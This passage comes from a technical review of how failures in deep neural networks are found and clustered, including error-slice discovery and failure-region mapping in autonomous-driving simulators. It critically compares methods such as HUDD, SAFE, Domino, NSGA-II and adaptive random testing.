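SAFE had an advantage here because it divided the failures into more clusters. For closed eyes, it typically found 26 clusters, with fewer than 20 pictures each on average, while HUDD found 14. Attaoui and colleagues point out that smaller clusters are more likely to contain similar pictures. A larger number of clusters can also match more of the listed causes.

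They also asked 19 doctoral students to choose from a list what the pictures in a SAFE cluster had in common. With five pictures, 89% chose correctly, compared with 74% with 15 pictures, though the difference was not statistically significant. Engineers could therefore save a lot of time by looking at a few pictures from each cluster. However, the students never saw pictures grouped at random, so the study can't show how often people find a pattern where there is none.

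Both methods also use the clusters to decide which new pictures to label for retraining. HUDD picks the unlabelled pictures closest to existing clusters. Fahmy and colleagues compared this with labelling the same number of random pictures:

| Network | Accuracy before | After adding random pictures | After adding HUDD's pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 95.95% | 95.80% | 96.23% |
| Closed eyes | 88.03% | 92.33% | 94.41% |
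| Head position | 44.07% | 66.30% | 68.13% |
| Facial landmarks | 44.99% | 73.83% | 75.23% |
| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 92.73% | 93.03% |
| Eyeglasses | 84.12% | 96.67% | 97.04% |

Retraining with HUDD's pictures raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, but most of that gain came from having more labelled pictures of any kind. HUDD beat the better of two simple alternatives by only 0.30 to 2.08 points. Attaoui and colleagues report that SAFE improved on the original networks by up to 35% and did better overall than HUDD.

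### Comparing failures with passes

Failures can form a cluster even when the feature they share did not cause them. Suppose a fifth of the test pictures show ships on open water, and a network fails on 10% of these and on 10% of everything else. A fifth of its failures will then show ships on open water, and they will probably form a tight cluster. A developer would have to look at the pictures the network classified correctly to discover that ships are no harder for it than anything else.

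Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked for a related problem by clustering all the test pictures, including the passes. They found no significant positive correlation between how many of these clusters a test set covered and how many fault clusters it reached. They took this as evidence that passes and failures generally fall in separate clusters. That doesn't follow, because the two counts can be uncorrelated even if the clusters overlap.

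*Error-slice discovery* uses the passes directly. An *error slice* is a group of inputs that have something in common and on which a network does worse than usual. *Domino* (2022) finds slices by grouping inputs with a statistical model that takes the network's errors into account. It takes its features from a second network that represents images and text in the same space, so it can also describe a slice in words.

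*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020) similarly looks for visual attributes whose presence or absence is associated with poor performance. It extracts these attributes with a separate network trained to be robust. On ImageNet, the method found important kinds of failure, and its visualisations helped people understand what the features meant.

Researchers can test these methods on slices they have planted themselves. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) used dcbench, a benchmark with 886 settings that contain planted slices. The slices involve a misleading correlation, a rare kind of picture, or wrong labels. The paper's method found all three types more precisely than Domino and two other methods.

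These comparisons often use a score called *precision at 10*, described in *CB-SLICE* (2026). For each discovered slice, the researcher takes the ten pictures most likely to belong to it and counts how many come from a planted slice. The planted slice gets the score of its best match among the discovered slices.

This scoring favours methods that propose many slices. If a planted slice makes up 10% of the pictures, ten random pictures will include one of its members on average. But the best of 20 random groups of ten will include about three, for a score of 30%. *CB-SLICE* allowed most of the methods it compared to propose between 2 and 20 slices, so interpreting a score fairly requires knowing how many slices the method proposed. *CB-SLICE* also reports what share of each planted slice falls in the proposed slice that best matches it, which precision at 10 does not measure.

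Even with planted slices, it can be unclear what counts as a correct answer. *GH-ESD* (2025) notes that a method may split one real slice into two or merge two into one, so the share of slices it appears to find depends on the rule for matching its slices to the real ones. *HiBug2* (2025) says that naturally occurring error slices have no ground truth and that the field has no standard way to evaluate them.

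### Whether the clusters correspond to causes

Clustering algorithms find clusters in almost any data. K-means always returns the number of groups the user specifies, even if the points are spread evenly. HDBSCAN can classify points as noise, but a researcher who tries hundreds of settings is likely to find one that produces neat groups.

Using another network's features makes these groups harder to interpret. VGG-16 will group pictures of ships together whether or not the tested network processes them similarly. HUDD avoids this by using the tested network's own neurons. SAFE nevertheless matched at least as large a share of its clusters to likely causes as HUDD did, so another network's features can be good enough for some tasks. None of these results rules out the possibility that the groupings are arbitrary, so other evidence is needed.

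One useful test is to form clusters from some of the failures and check whether new failures fall into them more often than new passes do. This would show whether the clusters can predict unseen failures, which ART would need them to do. The dcbench experiments come closest to this test, because they find slices in one set of pictures and score them on another. HUDD's small advantage over random selection is weaker evidence of the same kind. Aghababaeyan and colleagues used all the mispredictions to form their clusters, so they had none left to test them on.

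Recovering a known cause is stronger evidence, because the researcher knows the right answer. The simulator studies and dcbench provide some evidence of this kind, although the simulator studies relied on lists of likely causes instead of planting them. *TopoMap* (2025) plants the cause in the network itself, using a tool that imitates real mistakes in building and training networks. If a cluster corresponds to a fault, a few clusters should contain most of the inputs on which the altered network differs from the original. This design covers only alterations that the full test set can detect.

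A third test is whether repairing one cluster leaves the others unchanged. Aghababaeyan and colleagues ran this test on the ten largest clusters for each of two CIFAR-10 networks. They added 85% of a cluster's pictures to the training data, retrained the network and tested it on the remaining 15%, all of which the original network had failed on.

After retraining, ResNet20 classified 69% of the remaining pictures in the chosen cluster correctly, compared with 29.8% of pictures in other clusters. For the 12-layer network, the figures were 64.6% and 27.7%. (The published average for the chosen clusters is 66.64%, but the ten individual results average 64.64%.)

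The improvement in other clusters may have little to do with the added pictures, since it varied only from 27% to 31% whichever cluster was used. A network retrained on the original data alone might also correct some of its old mistakes, because training runs differ. The experiment didn't include this comparison, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the added pictures.

The larger improvement within the chosen cluster shows that its pictures have something relevant in common. Part of what they share may be their labels, because the clustering used both the correct label and the wrong one. If most pictures in a cluster are cats that the network misclassified as dogs, retraining on some of them could make it more likely to classify all the others as cats. Retraining on random failures with the same two labels would show whether the VGG-16 features add anything.

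The test also doesn't show that different clusters have different causes. Suppose a network misreads digits rotated by 30 to 60 degrees because its training data contained only upright ones. A developer could divide these failures into three equal ranges of rotation. Retraining on digits from one range would probably help most in that range, so all three groups would pass the test even though they have the same cause.

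*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) compared several combinations of clustering algorithms and then repeated the retraining test on three clusters. Again, the network improved more on the chosen cluster than on the others. The paper concludes that each cluster represents a unique fault, but the rotation example shows why this conclusion is too strong.

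*HiBug2* reports a similar experiment but concludes the opposite, that error slices are not distinct bugs. Each slice combines descriptions, such as a white object or a sitting pose. After the researchers repaired one slice, the model also improved on slices that shared one of its descriptions. This was a single repair using 20 additional pictures, but it shows why a developer should retest related slices before treating each as a separate problem.

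Researchers still treat the number of clusters as the number of faults. *CAFD* (2026), for example, adopts the method of Aghababaeyan and colleagues to measure how many faults a test set finds. But these counts depend heavily on the clustering algorithm. For networks that detect eyeglasses, HUDD divided 838 failures into 14 clusters, while SAFE typically divided a similar number into two. A tester who compares two test sets by the number of faults they find should therefore check whether the ranking holds under another clustering method.

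## Failure regions in driving simulations with few parameters

A few numbers can describe a driving test, even if the car steers by camera images with millions of pixels. In the lane-keeping tests that *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes, for example, the tester looks for road shapes on which the car leaves its lane, and the simulator generates the images. The tester can therefore measure the distance between two tests by their parameters instead of their images, and failures that look unrelated in the pixels may be close together in the parameter space.

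Suppose a pedestrian steps out when an approaching car is D metres away, and walks at v metres per second. The car drives at 10 metres per second and never brakes. The pedestrian walks 5 metres to reach the car's path and 2 more to clear it. If we ignore the car's length, a collision happens when

50/v < D < 70/v.

At 1 metre per second, the car hits the pedestrian if D is between 50 and 70, and at 2 metres per second if D is between 25 and 35. The failures form a curved strip. Physics bends the failure region without breaking it up, as the code before a fault does in Bishop's argument. A car with a working network would brake in time in most of these cases, and the remaining failures would probably lie in or near the strip.

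### Mapping the failures

With so few parameters, a tester can map the failures by running a grid of scenarios. In *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) did this for an industrial system that parks a car automatically. In each scenario, a pedestrian who is hidden at first crosses the car's path. The three parameters are the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the moment the pedestrian starts walking.

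They tried 25 values of each parameter, which made 15,625 runs. At 10 to 20 seconds a run, this took days (the paper gives both 43 and 86.8 hours). A run failed if the car came too close to the pedestrian while moving too fast. The loosest thresholds gave 558 failures (3.6% of runs), and the strictest gave 62 (0.4%).

They then gave several search methods 2,000 runs each. NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm, here keeps the scenarios with the smallest distances and highest speeds and alters them to make new ones. A second version also favours scenarios far from earlier ones. OMOPSO moves a swarm of scenarios towards the best found so far. The table shows how many failures each method found in one repetition, and the average distance, over ten repetitions, from a failing grid point to the nearest failure found. A smaller distance means better coverage.

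| Method | Failures found, loosest thresholds | Distance, loosest | Distance, strictest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 89 | 0.073 | 0.272 |
| NSGA-II | 429 | 0.231 | 0.438 |
| NSGA-II with diversity | 137 | 0.153 | 0.313 |
| OMOPSO | 57 | 0.106 | 0.451 |

About 21% of the simulations NSGA-II ran ended in failure, six times the overall rate, so the failures are close enough together for a search to exploit. But NSGA-II found failures in only part of the failing area, and random testing covered the whole area better. (With the strictest thresholds, random testing's lead over the two versions of NSGA-II was not statistically significant.) Sorokin and colleagues explain that the best trade-offs between distance and speed form a curve, whereas the failures fill an area. The search concentrates on the curve and tests few of the milder failures.

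*Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) reports the opposite, that a genetic algorithm found more diverse failures than random testing. The paper measured diversity by the average distance between pairs of failures, which can be high even when most of a region is empty. If half the failures are at 0 and half at 1, the average distance is about 0.5, compared with 0.33 if they are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

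An engineer also needs to describe a failure region in words. A *decision tree* does this by splitting the scenarios on one parameter at a time, which produces rules such as "fails if the bend is sharp and the speed is above 12". According to Sorokin and colleagues, work by Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2018) traced some failures to sharp bends, where the car might need a camera with a wider view. Each rule in a decision tree describes a box, so the tree would need many rules to follow a curved strip.

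The rules also depend on what the tester counts as one kind of failure. In *Paracosm*, Majumdar, Mathur and colleagues (2019) tested a network that follows another car, varying the starting gap, the other car's speed and colour, the fog and the number of lanes. Of 100 runs, 14 ended in a collision, and in 16 the car hardly moved. In thin fog there were 12 collisions and one run in which the car hardly moved, while in dense fog there were no collisions and 15 runs in which it hardly moved. These figures leave out two of the collisions. Fog clearly affects how the car fails, but a tree trained only on pass or fail might ignore it, because the failure rates were similar in thin fog (13 of 51 runs) and dense fog (15 of 49).

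Some inputs have no parameters to set in advance, but the tester can still measure their features, such as how bold and how broken the strokes of a handwritten digit are. *DeepHyperion* (2021) divides a map of such features into cells, keeps altering inputs to fill them, and saves the input in each cell that makes the system behave worst. A cell can contain a failure even when most inputs there pass. If 1% fail and the search tries 300, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. DeepJanus, a 2020 method by Riccio and Tonella, instead searches for the borders between passing and failing inputs, which show more about how far a failure region extends.

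### Predicting the runs nobody has made

A *surrogate model* predicts the results of runs the tester hasn't made. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) applied one to an aircraft's runway detector. The simulation had two parameters, the angle of approach and the distance to the runway, and each simulated picture gave only a yes-or-no result.

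Moss and colleagues use a Gaussian process, which gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every point. They assume that the correlation between two results falls with the distance d between them as exp(−d/ℓ), where ℓ is a constant. Zhou and colleagues' version of ART uses the same formula for how far failures extend, but only to choose tests away from passes. Moss and colleagues choose new runs in three ways: where the model's uncertainty is highest, where the predicted chance of failure is near one half, and inside the predicted failure regions.

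They also give more weight to approaches that are likely in service, because a region's share of the parameter space isn't the same as its share of real use. Their estimates of the failure probability were more accurate than those of other methods and needed orders of magnitude fewer runs. The method is already helping to certify parts of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

A surrogate can also find separate failure regions that other methods miss. In one driving test in *An Interaction-aware Evaluation Method for Highly Automated Vehicles* (2021), the failures formed three regions. With 400 runs, uniform sampling and a search that converges on the worst result each found one region. Sampling guided by a Gaussian process surrogate found all three.

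### Even spreading against guided search

No published study appears to have compared FSCS with both random testing and guided search in a driving simulator. The closest is an experiment by Majumdar and colleagues that used a Halton sequence, the quasi-random method described earlier. A network drove towards a pedestrian, and the parameters were the pedestrian's speed and the distance at which they stepped out. Each method had 100 runs. Four of the methods spent their last 15 runs on a *local search*, which made three small changes to each of the five most promising scenarios.

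| Method | Largest empty rectangle, share of domain | Failures | Fastest collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9.2% | 7 | 10.5 m/s |
| Halton | 4.1% | 10 | 11.3 m/s |
| Random, then search near fast collisions | 10.9% | 13 | 11.1 m/s |
| Halton, then search near fast collisions | 4.3% | 20 | 11.9 m/s |
| Random, then search near misses | 12.6% | 13 | 10.5 m/s |
| Halton, then search near misses | 4.3% | 13 | 11.4 m/s |

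The Halton sequence left much smaller gaps, but the difference between 7 and 10 failures could easily be chance, since each method ran only once. The table also doesn't show how soon each method found its first failure, which is where even spreading should help.

The local search is more informative. A Halton sequence always produces the same points, so the first 85 runs should have been the same with and without the search. Those runs contained at most 10 failures. If the simulator gave repeatable results, at least 10 of the 15 extra runs near fast collisions must therefore have failed. This is strong evidence that failures cluster, though it comes from a single small experiment. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) also found that many near misses turned into failures after minimal changes.

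Guided methods usually find more failures than methods that spread tests evenly. In *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021) ran seven scenarios in the driving simulator CARLA for 30 minutes each. A method that favoured parameter values seen in earlier failures found the most failures. One that balanced this with exploration found slightly fewer but more varied failures, and a Halton sequence, which spreads tests evenly, found the fewest. Both guided methods learn about each parameter separately, so they could be less effective when failures form a diagonal strip, where failure depends on the combination of two values and no single value is especially dangerous.

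More recent work also favours guided search. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports a search that covered 84% of the safety-critical scenarios, substantially more than a genetic algorithm or random testing. But *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) argues that existing methods concentrate on scenarios already close to a collision. Sorokin and colleagues found much the same weakness in NSGA-II.

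Sorokin and colleagues also report that NSGA-II found its first failure sooner than random testing did, after 1.5 iterations instead of 5 with the loosest thresholds and after 3.4 instead of 10 with the strictest. An iteration of NSGA-II is 40 runs. If an iteration of random testing is also 40 runs, the first comparison looks wrong, because random testing should need only 1.3 iterations on average at a failure rate of 3.6%. With the strictest thresholds it should need about 7, so NSGA-II's advantage there is more believable.

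They also came close to testing ART. To check the grid, they made a second map with *farthest-point sampling*, which places each new point as far as possible from all earlier ones. This is the max-min rule of FSCS with every possible input as a candidate. But they used it only to map the failures and didn't report how soon it found the first one.

### Whether driving tests suit ART

Simulated driving seems ideal for ART because runs are slow and there are few parameters. When each run takes 10 to 20 seconds, computing distances between tests adds negligible time. In the parking example, random testing needs about 252 runs to find a failure under the strictest thresholds. Perfectly spaced tests would need about 127, saving 20 to 40 minutes. Under the loosest thresholds, they would save less than five minutes.

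FSCS would probably save far fewer tests than perfect spacing. In the simulations by Huang and colleagues, it saved almost none when the failures filled a strip. I expect strips to be common in driving, because many driving failures depend on two road users reaching the same place at the same time. A driving test with five parameters has far fewer dimensions than a picture, but still too many for plain FSCS.

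Some parameters also don't affect the result. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of 52 scenarios of which only 4 were distinct. The other 48 differed from them only in objects that didn't affect how the car should drive. If the distance between scenarios included such objects, these repeats would count as new tests.

The oracle is simple to automate, but defining a failure is harder than it seems. Changing the thresholds reduced the number of failures in the parking map from 558 to 62. Majumdar and colleagues had to add a rule that the car must move, because a stationary car would otherwise pass by never hitting anyone. A simulator also records how close the car came to a collision, and ART's biggest disadvantage is that it ignores this distance. It treats a miss by 10 centimetres like a miss by 10 metres, while guided search moves directly towards the near misses.

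ART may be more useful for mapping failures than for finding the first one. Random testing already covered the failing area better than the searches did, and more evenly spread tests should leave smaller gaps. Nobody seems to have tested this in a driving simulator.

### When the same scenario gives different results

A pass is weaker evidence about nearby scenarios if the same scenario might fail on the next run. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran each of 220 CARLA scenarios ten times without changing anything. The results differed between runs in 96 scenarios (43.6%). In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, they differed in only 3 of 1,000, but the scenarios were different and the driving system was simpler.

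Osikowicz and colleagues compared the number of violations of each safety rule between runs, so the 43.6% can include scenarios that failed every time, such as one with one collision in some runs and two in others. Still, collisions with other vehicles were among the least repeatable results. In one scenario, a car in the next lane sometimes pulled ahead and cut in, causing a severe crash, and sometimes stayed behind, causing a milder one. CARLA also has a known bug in its collision detection, which may explain part of the variation.

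The effect on ART is easy to calculate in the ideal case. Suppose every scenario in a failure region fails with probability p on each run. Random testing then needs 1/(pθ) runs on average. Perfectly spaced tests cover the whole domain in 1/θ runs, but each time they do so they detect the region only with probability p. If edges don't matter and θ is small, they need

(1/p − 1/2)/θ

runs on average, a saving of p/2. If p is 1, this is the familiar limit of one half. If p is 0.5, the largest possible saving is 25%. Running every scenario several times gives a clearer verdict, but the repeats may take longer than the saved tests would have.

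Failure regions are also harder to map when the same test can give different results. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) discarded the 1% to 5% of tests whose results changed. If such tests lie mostly near the edges of failure regions, discarding them makes the edges look sharper than they are.

A region may also break up at a finer scale than the map shows. In the parking study, grids of 1,000 and 15,625 runs gave nearly the same scores under the loosest thresholds, which suggests that the larger regions are real. Under the strictest thresholds, a grid of 1,000 runs would contain only about four failures, and random testing's score fell from 0.382 to 0.272 on the finer grid. Sorokin and colleagues acknowledge that some regions may be smaller than the gaps between points in even their finest grid.

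### Failures outside the chosen parameters

A map can't show failures that depend on a parameter the tester never varied. Majumdar and colleagues also tested a network that marks which pixels show the road. The network found 69% to 83% of the road pixels at noon but only 51% to 60% in the evening, whatever the number of lanes or cars. A tester who simulated only noon light would have missed the drop. Yet testers usually choose the parameters themselves instead of taking them from crash records, as *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) points out.

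Other variables are hidden even from the tester. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) notes that CARLA doesn't record how many pedestrians and other vehicles it actually placed in a scene. Two runs with the same settings may therefore test different scenes.

A *generative model* could provide coordinates for things that are hard to list, such as the look of a street. It learns from examples how to turn a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture or a scenario, and a tester could spread tests over these vectors. But a latent vector may still have a hundred numbers, and with that many, the distances between random vectors become nearly equal. The max-min rule would also tend to pick unusual vectors, for which the model had few training examples and is more likely to produce nonsense.

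Invalid inputs are a problem even with simpler coordinates. Besides the parking system, Sorokin and colleagues tested a digit classifier by moving the points that define a digit's strokes. To keep the digits readable, they made only small moves and started from digits close to the original. These precautions reduce the number of unreadable digits but can't rule them out.

*Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes measures of realism that compare generated driving scenarios with real ones, for example by speed or time to collision. A set of scenarios can match real traffic on such averages and still include physically impossible events, such as a car sliding sideways through a wall.

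Parameters chosen by hand can also produce implausible tests. The pedestrian in Majumdar and colleagues' experiment crossed at up to 10 metres per second, close to the pace of an Olympic sprinter, while every pedestrian in the network's training data walked at 1 metre per second. A collision at the top of that range counts as a failure under the oracle's rule, but a developer would have good reason to fix collisions with slower pedestrians first.
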